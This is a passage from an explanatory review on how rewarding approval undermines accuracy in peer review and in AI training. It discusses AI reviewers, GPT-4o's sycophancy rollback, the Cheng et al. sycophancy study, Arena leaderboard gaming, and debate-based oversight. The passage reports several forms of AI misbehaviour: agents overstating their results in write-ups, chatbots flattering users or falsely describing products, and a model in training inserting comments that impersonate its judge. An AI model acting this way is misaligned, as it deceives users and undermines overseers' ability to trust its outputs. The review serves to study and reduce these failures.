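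Changes in style alone also raised scores. When an AI system rewrote 40% of the text in human-written papers, paragraph by paragraph and while preserving the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just short of the study's acceptance threshold of 6.

Papers about the limitations and risks of AI models hardly benefited from revision. GPT-5.5's average score for a group of them fell from 5.00 to 4.75 after five revisions, although human reviewers had accepted several of them at the conference. All three AI reviewers also scored such papers 0.3 to 0.5 points lower than papers proposing new methods with the same human scores. If AI reviewers also penalise papers for discussing their own weaknesses, an author who revises to please them has a reason to cut that discussion. Human referees, by contrast, got researchers to admit more limitations in their trial reports. Li and colleagues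 didn't test whether the revisions played down the papers' findings.

### When the AI author can run experiments

In that study, only the text of the papers could change. Vats and colleagues built a system, AppliedScientist, that can also edit a paper's code, run new experiments and add the results. They gave it 25 rejected and 5 borderline ICLR papers and put each through five rounds of revision, at a cost of about $65 per paper. Published reviews guided the first round and an AI reviewer guided the rest. The AI reviewer assessed each version with no memory of earlier drafts, comments or scores, so it could not check whether AppliedScientist had followed its advice.

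The reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for the best version of each. Scores from Stanford Reviewer, a second AI reviewer whose reports the author never saw, rose from 5.50 to 6.15 for the same versions, a little over half as much. Vats and colleagues conclude that the papers got better, rather than just better suited to one reviewer.

The outside score strengthens the design but isn't conclusive, because two AI reviewers may share preferences, as the three in Li and colleagues' study did when they favoured papers that people didn't. Taking each paper's best version also inflates the gain. If all five revisions were as good as the original and the reviewer's scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of the five would still score about 0.6 points higher on average. Average scores also rose from round to round, so chance doesn't explain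 the whole gain.

Vats and colleagues also had the system revise its papers using the same general instructions each time, without a reviewer's comments. The scores of these papers rose much less. But only the reviewer whose advice the other papers had followed scored them; Stanford Reviewer did not. Following a reviewer's advice would raise that reviewer's scores whether or not the advice was good.

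The kinds of criticism that survived are better evidence that the reviewer wasn't easy to win over. The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the underlying idea. Vats and colleagues had forbidden it to replace a paper's central contribution, so it had no honest way to fix most novelty problems, and it didn't persuade the reviewer to drop them either. Of the 17 objections to the idea that remained in the final reviews, 14 cited earlier papers. The researchers checked all 23 cited papers and found that they existed and supported the objections.

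AppliedScientist therefore did much of the work that human authors resist, such as adding new analyses, which authors in Stephen's sample usually declined to do. New analyses are easier for a system that can run an experiment overnight. The extra work could make papers more accurate, but readers may not be told which analyses were unplanned, as Hopewell and colleagues found was often the case in medical trials.

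*APRES* (2026) describes a more restricted loop. An AI reviewer scores a paper, an AI writer proposes changes, and the system keeps revising whichever version has scored best so far. The reviewer's rubric is designed to predict how often other researchers will cite the paper. According to Vats and colleagues, the writer can change only the presentation, not the experimental results. This prevents it from inventing data, but it can still raise the score by making a weak result sound more important.

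### How models report their own results

A loop is also less reliable if the AI writer misreports its work, and the research group Epoch AI found signs of this in recent models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but the agents' write-ups overstated their results. A reviewer who saw only the write-up would be in the same position as the evaluator who reads the repair agent's log and never sees the software.

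In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models that attempted tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A high benchmark score therefore doesn't guarantee that the people who need the work will find it good enough.

Neither study isolates the effect of feedback, because neither compared models that received an evaluator's comments with models that didn't. The overstatement could come from training on approval, from imitating human papers that oversell their results, or from honest mistakes in reading the data.

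## What happened in deployed AI systems

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, with a version trained partly on users' ratings. Four days later, it began restoring an earlier version. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin" and welcomed the fuller one OpenAI published within days, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

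### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published guidelines, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed the model's memory of earlier conversations and added newer data. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

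Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The formula for how training changes a behaviour shows how this could happen. In the earlier example, where corrections score half a point above agreement, training at $\beta = 4$ reduces agreement with mistaken users from 30% to 5%. Suppose the thumbs signal and a second change each shift the gap by 0.3 towards agreement. With either change alone, corrections still lead by 0.2 and agreement falls from 30% to 16%, so a team testing the changes one at a time would see sycophancy fall in both tests. With both changes, agreement scores 0.1 above corrections and its rate rises to 39%.

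The checks before release mostly looked good. Neither the offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding, nor an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version, revealed a problem. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", and some worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while, yet none of its release tests measured it. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the test results, and it released the update because the users who had tried it liked it.

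The A/B test was poor evidence for that decision. It tracked ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn good ratings. The company was therefore using the same kind of approval to train the model and to judge whether the training had worked. The testers' doubts were vague, but they came from a different source.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded from usage and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

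OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let problems with personality, reliability or deception block a launch even if A/B tests look good. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight and sometimes let volunteers try an update first. In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which would penalise flattery that people tire of. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and users may stay satisfied with a chatbot that encouraged them in a bad decision.

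### What a company's own account can establish

Only insiders know which signals went into the reward, so OpenAI's account is the best available evidence of what the company did. The account is also fairly credible where it embarrasses the company, as in the admission that managers went ahead despite the testers' doubts.

The account is much weaker evidence about cause. OpenAI wrote that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback was "likely" to have amplified the shift. The company could have tested this by retraining the update without the thumbs signal and comparing the sycophancy of the two versions. Neither account reports this comparison or any measurement of the model's sycophancy before and after the update. Experiments by Williams and colleagues make the explanation plausible, because training on simulated users' thumbs-ups taught a chatbot to encourage harmful behaviour.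 But they can't show how much of the change in GPT-4o came from the thumbs signal and how much from memory, the new data or the combination.

The problem may have begun before April 2025. Researchers who tested a November 2024 version of GPT-4o found that it already sided with users far more often than human advisers did.

### How often models side with users

That test was part of a larger study. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, examined 11 models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They measured what they call *social sycophancy*, which includes endorsing what a user has done or plans to do. Such questions seldom have an answer key, so the researchers compared the models with people where they could. They used three sets of prompts:

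- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a reply from a newspaper columnist or a highly rated comment on the website Reddit
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all of them cases in which the community had decided that they did
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature

The paper's abstract reports that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This figure is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. On the advice questions, human advisers endorsed the user in 39% of the replies that took a clear side, while the models did so in 87% on average. The models' rate was therefore 48 points higher, more than twice the human rate.

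The overall 49 matches the average of the results for the three sets (48, 51 and 47), but only the 48 compares the models with a human rate that could have come out differently. The models cleared the writer in 51% of the forum posts, where the human rate is zero because the researchers chose only posts that the community had condemned. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so a coin toss would also have cleared about half of the writers. This figure alone can't distinguish a bias towards the user from poor judgement. The 47 is the rate at which the models endorsed harmful actions, with no human rate for comparison.

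An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gives the counts behind the advice figures. Most replies took no clear side, and the published rates leave those out. Including them changes the picture:

| Replies to requests for advice | Human advisers | Average of the 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly endorsed the user's action | 12% | 25% |
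| Explicitly disapproved | 19% | 3% |
| Did neither | 69% | 72% |

The models endorsed users about twice as often as people did. They also hardly ever objected, which was a larger difference from people and may matter more to someone about to make a mistake.

Among replies that took a clear side on the harmful statements, the share that endorsed them ranged from 22% for a Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek's, with Claude at 29% and GPT-4o at 67%. GPT-5's rate was 57%, but it took a clear side only 8% of the time. All the developers have reason to want satisfied users, so this wide spread suggests that their training choices matter a lot. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

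The human baseline is open to dispute. Strangers on Reddit have no friendship to protect, and the readers who vote their comments up may enjoy bluntness. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a letter to the journal *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng accepted the study's main findings but questioned its methods and interpretation. Cheng and colleagues conceded in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that any single baseline is imperfect, because people use one chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. They added that their findings held when they used paid crowdworkers' judgements as the baseline instead. It is unknown whether the judgements of users' friends would be closer to the models' or further from them.

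### Why people return to an agreeable model

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them at fault, and read a reply that either defended or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows the estimated effect of the agreeable version, in points on a seven-point scale.

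| | Imagined dispute, varying the tone | Imagined dispute, varying the stated source | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also had more trust in the agreeable version's competence and honesty. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read an agreeable reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. A warm, chatty tone had no detectable effect on their judgements about the dispute. People rated the same reply lower when they were told it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much.

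The experiments compared being defended with being criticised and had no neutral version, so a critical reply may have put people off as much as an agreeable one attracted them. The live chats used conflicts that the researchers had chosen to be ambiguous, and nobody established who had been right. Those results show that the model can change a person's mind about a dispute, but not that it made the person's view less accurate. The imagined disputes come closer to testing accuracy, if one accepts the community's verdict as the standard. After a single session, participants reported what they intended to do, and the researchers didn't follow them to see whether they came back.

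People may not realise that they are being flattered. In the earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues found that participants were about as likely to describe the agreeable model as objective (7%) as the critical one (8%). An example from Stanford University (2026) helps explain why. A user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model's reply described the behaviour as "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. The reply never stated that the lie was acceptable, but its academic wording made approval look like analysis.

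Even a modest preference can have a large effect once developers train on it. In the live chats, the agreeable version was rated 0.46 points higher on quality. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, the confidence interval implies about a 59% chance that a random person who got the agreeable version would give a higher rating than a random person who got the critical one. In the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.37. A model that starts out agreeing 30% of the time would then agree 38% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 65% at $\beta = 4$. This is only an illustration, because developers combine many signals and the experiment exaggerated the contrast between the versions.

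Besides shaping training, users' approval influences which version a company releases, as in OpenAI's A/B test. It also brings people back to the product, which gives the company a commercial reason not to change the behaviour. Cheng and colleagues therefore doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem and call for regulators to require audits before release. None of the companies commented directly on the study, according to Fortune (2026).

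OpenAI's rollback is a partial counterexample, since the company withdrew a model that test users had liked. But that model was conspicuously sycophantic. Users are less likely to complain about milder sycophancy that they mistake for balanced advice, so companies have less reason to correct it. The study also didn't examine training, so it can't show that users' preferences caused the high rates. Yang and colleagues found that smaller models were already very sycophantic before preference training.

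### Leaderboards that rank companies by votes

Companies also compete for the approval of people who may never become their customers. On Chatbot Arena, a website later called LMArena and then Arena, a visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry statistical model to the votes and publishes a ranking, which journalists, researchers and AI companies follow closely. LMArena reports collecting more than 3 million votes on over 400 public models and running more than 300 tests of models before their release.

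In April 2025, Meta entered a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental on LMArena's leaderboard, where it came second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (Digital Watch, *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*). Meta had released a different version to the public. In a post that Willison reproduced, LMArena's operators said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was customised "to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the entry's contests, and The Decoder (2025) noted that its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When the operators added the public version, it placed 32nd, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

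In Meta's defence, the rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and the name included the word "Experimental", as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in a podcast quoted by Willison that tuning a version to reach the top had been "relatively easy", and that the released model had no such tuning. The gap of 30 places shows how far tuning for voters can move a model in the rankings. Nobody seems to have compared the two versions' accuracy, so the tuning may have raised it, lowered it or left it unchanged.

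*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million contests and showed that Meta's entry was part of a wider practice, in which some companies privately tested many unreleased versions and published only the score of the one they chose. This is best-of-N applied to whole models, with the public as the evaluator. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

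How much the practice raises scores is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage, but about 50 points from twenty in another. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of contests. They also entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard.

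Arena replied that the simulated gains depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions vary, and that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. Both objections are sound. Arena calculated that choosing the best of 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, equivalent to a win rate of less than 52%, and that this gain shrinks as new votes arrive. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for. It agreed that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the resulting score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

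The reply addresses high scores that come from chance but not those that come from voters' preference for a style. New votes will lower the score of a version that did well by chance, but not of one that did well because voters like its style, since new voters will like it too. Suppose 27 versions are equally accurate, but differences in style spread their true scores with a standard deviation of 15 points. The most appealing version will be about 30 points above the average, and more votes will not remove that lead. The operators argue that any substantial gain must come from real improvements to the model, which is true only if whatever voters prefer counts as an improvement. Willison similarly complained that their first response ignored the incentive to game the ranking.

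Developers can also use votes in training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge instead of human voters, so the experiment can't show how much the model would have risen on Arena's leaderboard. The result still suggests that a developer can get much better at what one evaluator rewards without much general improvement.

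The operators had been working on the problem of taste before these disputes. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), they introduced *style control*, which estimates how much length and formatting affect votes and adjusts the ranking accordingly. In a simplified form with only one feature, the log-odds that model A beats model B become

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = (s_A - s_B) + \gamma\, d$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the models' adjusted scores, $d$ is how much longer A's answer is, and $\gamma$ is the estimated effect of length on the vote. A model that wins only by writing more gets its credit through $\gamma d$ and not through its score. The adjustment changed the ranking. A later version from Arena also controls for emoji and positive sentiment. It lowered the position of Meta's experimental model and raised that of Claude 3.7.

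Style control can't establish which model is more accurate. If careful answers tend to be longer, the adjustment removes credit they earned, and Arena acknowledges that positive sentiment may also correlate with quality. The adjustment covers only the features someone thought to measure. It has no term for agreement with the user, which Chatbot Arena's voters also favoured in the data Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed.

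## Trials of ways to tie approval to accuracy

Style control corrects a ranking after people have voted. Journals and AI researchers have also tried changing the feedback itself, so that authors and models earn approval by being accurate.

### Telling referees what to check

Hopewell and colleagues found that referees seldom notice when a trial report leaves something out. Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues (2025), in *Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal?*, examined two randomised trials that tried to fix this. Journals reviewed some manuscripts as usual. For the others, they also emailed the referees a reminder to check ten important items that authors often report badly. An earlier analysis had found that the reminder did not improve the published articles. Ramirez and colleagues read the referees' reports on 533 of the manuscripts to find out why.

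The reminder did change what referees asked for. Referees who received it requested clarification of 21.1% of the ten items, compared with 13.1% for those who did not. Ramirez and colleagues report that this 8.0-percentage-point gap shrank to 4.2 points when they counted only requests on papers that were later published, and to 2.6 points when they counted only requested items that the published paper reported adequately.

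Most of the first drop comes from the method of calculation, because the smaller figures are still divided by the total number of manuscripts, including those the journals rejected. The last two rows of the table use the study's counts but divide them by the number of published papers only.

| Share of the ten items | With reminder | Without | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referees asked about it (all manuscripts) | 21.1% | 13.1% | 8.0 |
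| Referees asked about it (published papers) | 20.5% | 13.0% | 7.6 |
| Referees asked and the paper reported it adequately (published papers) | 11.5% | 6.9% | 4.6 |

Authors therefore caused most of the real loss. The reminder led to more requests but hardly changed how often authors met them. They adequately reported 56% of the requested items in the reminder group and 53% in the other group. The remaining 4.6 points amount to about half an item per paper. The researchers designed the trials to detect a difference of a whole item, so the trials could easily have missed a benefit this small.

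Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End-Points of Randomised Trials (the PRE-REPORT study)*, gave referees trial registration details instead of a reminder. Researchers are supposed to register a trial's primary outcome before they enrol patients, so a referee who sees the registration can tell whether the paper reports a different one. Thirteen journals began sending referees this information at different times during the study (a stepped-wedge design).

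Among the 173 trials that the journals accepted, the published outcome matched a clear, previously registered one in 38% before the change and 40% after it. The adjusted estimate was a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from a fall of 27 to a rise of 15, so a moderate benefit remains possible. Referees also had limited power to raise the match rate, because they could only reject a paper if its trial had not been registered in time or its registered outcome was vague.

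### Accepting papers before the results exist

In a *registered report*, referees review the research question and the plan before anyone collects data. If they approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it. Like the reviewers in Mahoney's experiment who saw no results, these referees can't favour a paper for confirming their views. They can also suggest improvements to the experiment before it begins, whereas ordinary referees can often improve only the write-up.

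*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* describes a comparison of 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary articles from the same journals. The main result was negative in 56% of the registered reports and 4% of the ordinary articles. Researchers' hypotheses are unlikely to be right 96% of the time, so the ordinary articles probably leave out many failures. But the formats were not randomly assigned, and researchers who choose registered reports may test riskier ideas.

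Parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic powers, provides a rough way to check the accuracy of published results. If no such powers exist, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance. *Registered reports*, an analysis of early examples from this field, found that 8.4% of 131 tests in registered reports were significant, compared with 28.4% of 232 tests in other papers. The confidence interval for the registered reports, 4.0% to 16.8%, includes the 5% expected by chance. A reader who doubts psychic powers would therefore consider the registered reports much more accurate.

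Writing the plan down in advance may account for much of this. *Study preregistration* examined parapsychology studies whose plans had been filed in a public registry without a promise of publication. These studies supported 16% of their hypotheses, compared with 46.6% in studies without a registered plan. However, 15 of the 53 eligible studies in the registry had posted no results, and some of those might have been reported if publication had been promised.

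Registered reports also seem to sacrifice little originality. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* summarises a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports much higher for rigour than 57 standard papers, and about the same for novelty. Those ratings are again a form of approval, so the parapsychology results are better evidence about accuracy.

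### Subtracting a score for agreement

AI developers can change an evaluator more directly, because a reward is a number and they can subtract from it. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, but did not test it. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tested a simpler version. They trained a *linear probe*, a small classifier that reads a reward model's internal activity, on about 400 examples of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. The probe gives each answer a sycophancy score $S$, and the new reward is

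$$\hat r = r - \lambda S$$

They chose $\lambda$ so that the penalty would vary three-quarters as much as the original reward. For example, if rewards typically varied by 1 point and sycophancy scores by 3, $\lambda$ would be 0.25. They also found that a probe trained only on matters of opinion would penalise all agreement, even with a user who says the earth is round. So they added examples in which agreement counted as sycophantic only if the user was wrong.

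In the test, a language model commented on 300 poems after the user had said "I really like the poem" or "I really dislike the poem". The reward was then used to select the best of N comments, with N up to 32. As N grew, the selected comments followed the user's opinion more closely under the original reward but less closely with the penalty. In a smaller test with another reward model, selection reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further.

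There is no correct answer to check comments on a poem against, so this result shows that the model's tone depended less on the user, but not that its comments were more accurate. Papadatos and Freedman also didn't train a model on the new reward, and doing so might only have moved the problem from the reward model to the probe. Fein and colleagues' attempt to remove the preference for agreement from newer reward models had harmful side effects. Shapira and colleagues consider it fairly easy to reduce sycophancy with a reliable detector. The harder question, in their view, is whether developers can do so without losing the other benefits of training.

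### Rating advice after the consequences are known

A customer who rates a shopping chatbot at the end of a chat is partly rating how good they expect the product to be, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating. Exaggeration is more likely to backfire if the customer gives the rating after the product arrives. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this idea in training. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so they had a language model simulate the customer's purchase and its outcome before giving feedback. What the chatbot says about the simulated product doesn't affect whether it meets the customer's needs, so the chatbot gains nothing by misrepresenting it.

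In the main test, a chatbot knew the prices and features of three products, and a simulated customer needed a particular feature, such as a screen with 8K resolution. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. When customers gave feedback immediately, their satisfaction rose during training, but their average score fell below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had 8K screens when none did. When customers gave feedback in hindsight, after learning the outcome of their choice, both satisfaction and the score rose.

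Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People couldn't tell the chatbots apart until they learned what they had bought. An A/B test based on immediate ratings, like the one OpenAI relied on before releasing its GPT-4o update, would have shown no meaningful difference between them.

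This is the clearest improvement in accuracy from any change to feedback with real users, but the task suited the method because a table of features settles questions such as whether a screen has 8K resolution. For a chatbot that gives medical or career advice, the simulator would have to predict consequences years ahead, and its mistakes would become part of the feedback. Hindsight can also be one-sided, because people who bought nothing learned nothing further and so couldn't mark the chatbot down for talking them out of a good purchase. Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot learned a similar trick.

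### Giving the judge an opposing argument

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a less capable judge picks one. The method relies on truth being easier to defend than falsehood when an opponent is looking for mistakes.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about short stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Software marked every quotation that matched the story, and the judges knew to trust only those. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

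| Help available | Accuracy of human judges | Accuracy of LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the AI systems more persuasive, for example by generating many arguments and choosing the one most likely to convince a judge. More persuasive advisers made LLM judges less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. Selecting for approval therefore improved accuracy only when an opponent could respond. The researchers limit this finding to settings with verifiable evidence. Without the quotation check, a debater could invent a different story and the judge could not detect it.

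Later tests without hidden texts or verified quotations gave weaker results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments before and after they read a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the accuracy of people who heard from a single adviser stayed at about 50%. But the debate group started below chance, so random guessing would also have raised its accuracy to 50%. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that was not statistically significant.

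True claims may also have a smaller persuasive advantage over false ones than debate requires. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models were equally persuasive when arguing for true and false claims, unless the person was already confident of the truth. Those conversations had no opponent to expose the falsehoods, so the result raises a concern about debate but doesn't test it.

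Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when a critic helps a model judge another model's answers. One model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic argued for or against the solution, and a weaker model judged it. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, lowering the judge's rate of approving wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting them, and the judge checked the solution less often when there was a critic. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the benefit of a single critique.

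### Training against a critic

These experiments test whether a judge can find the truth, but not what a model learns from trying to win. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found, in a small test on ten programming questions, that selecting the answers a judge liked most lowered accuracy. Accuracy did not fall when the exchange included a critic.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran full training on mathematics problems. A Gemini model wrote solutions and a weaker Gemini model judged them. In one version the judge worked alone, and in another it also read a critique. The model that wrote the solutions also wrote the critiques, and as critic it earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used an answer key only to measure accuracy.

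With the judge alone, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. This stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

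The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though some errors take longer to explain. When they weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. The software that Khan and colleagues used to verify quotations might have caught these. Adding a second round, in which the solution's author could reply, made the weakened judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues expect a critic to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it, so debate partly moves the risk of exploitation from the author to the critic.

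Other designs try not to reward persuasion at all. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which AI systems work together to narrow a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can check. Developers may not yet use any of these methods on their main products. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

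### Rewards that a program can check

The most accurate model in Kenton and colleagues' experiment was trained without a judge. A program rewarded it only when its final answer matched the answer key, and its accuracy peaked at 77.3%. Debate had closed a little under half of the gap between the accuracy of the judge working alone and this peak. Developers can similarly reward models for writing code that passes *unit tests*, which check whether a program gives the right output for chosen inputs, or for writing mathematical proofs in which software verifies every step.

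A model can't flatter a program that checks its output, but it can exploit whatever the program fails to check. If the tests for a sorting program use only three lists, a model could write code that returns three stored answers, which would pass every test but fail on other lists. Wen and colleagues' reward for passing the two easiest tests had a similar weakness. Proof checkers leave much less room for this, although someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. A program that compares only final answers can also reward a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning.

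Shapira and colleagues would call a check that favours wrong answers a specification failure. The developer wrote the check badly, and a better check would remove the problem. Raters' preference for agreement is harder to fix, because a reward model that reproduces it is working as designed.

The larger limitation is that much useful work has no such check. No program can decide whether an essay is insightful or whether someone should apologise to a friend. Elasky and colleagues note that AI has progressed more slowly in areas such as creative writing and experiment design, where training still depends heavily on experts' labels and LLM ratings. One possible extension is to reward each step of a piece of work, but the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics and programming, and that open-ended work by AI agents often lacks suitable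 labels. Debate might help, but Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones when no objective answer exists. Training on checkable questions also doesn't reliably make a model less sycophantic on others, as Yang and colleagues' results for OLMo 3 showed.

### Instructions and incentives

In both fields, changing what evaluators look for has been easier than changing what authors finally do. Referees who received a reminder asked for more, but the published papers in that group still reported 135 of the 308 requested items inadequately. The authors had little reason to do better, since the journals accepted their papers anyway. Registered reports change the condition for acceptance, and their results differ much more from those of ordinary papers. But authors weren't randomly assigned to the format, so some of that difference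 may come from who chooses it.

Kenton and colleagues found that incentives overrode instructions within a single training run. They told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected them, and by late in training it rarely conceded. In another run, they told the model to give wrong answers, but training on the judge's approval led it back to solving the problems correctly, probably because this was an easier way to win the judge's approval.

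A model in training follows its reward much more closely than a scientist follows a referee, because the scientist can argue or try another journal. A better reward can therefore improve a model's answers quickly, but any flaw in the new evaluator will also affect them. At journals, useful requests can go unanswered, and Ramirez and colleagues recommend that staff make sure authors address every request about missing information. That should work for checklist items, which are rarely a matter of taste. If journals enforced all other requests as strictly, authors would also have to make changes they now rightly refuse.
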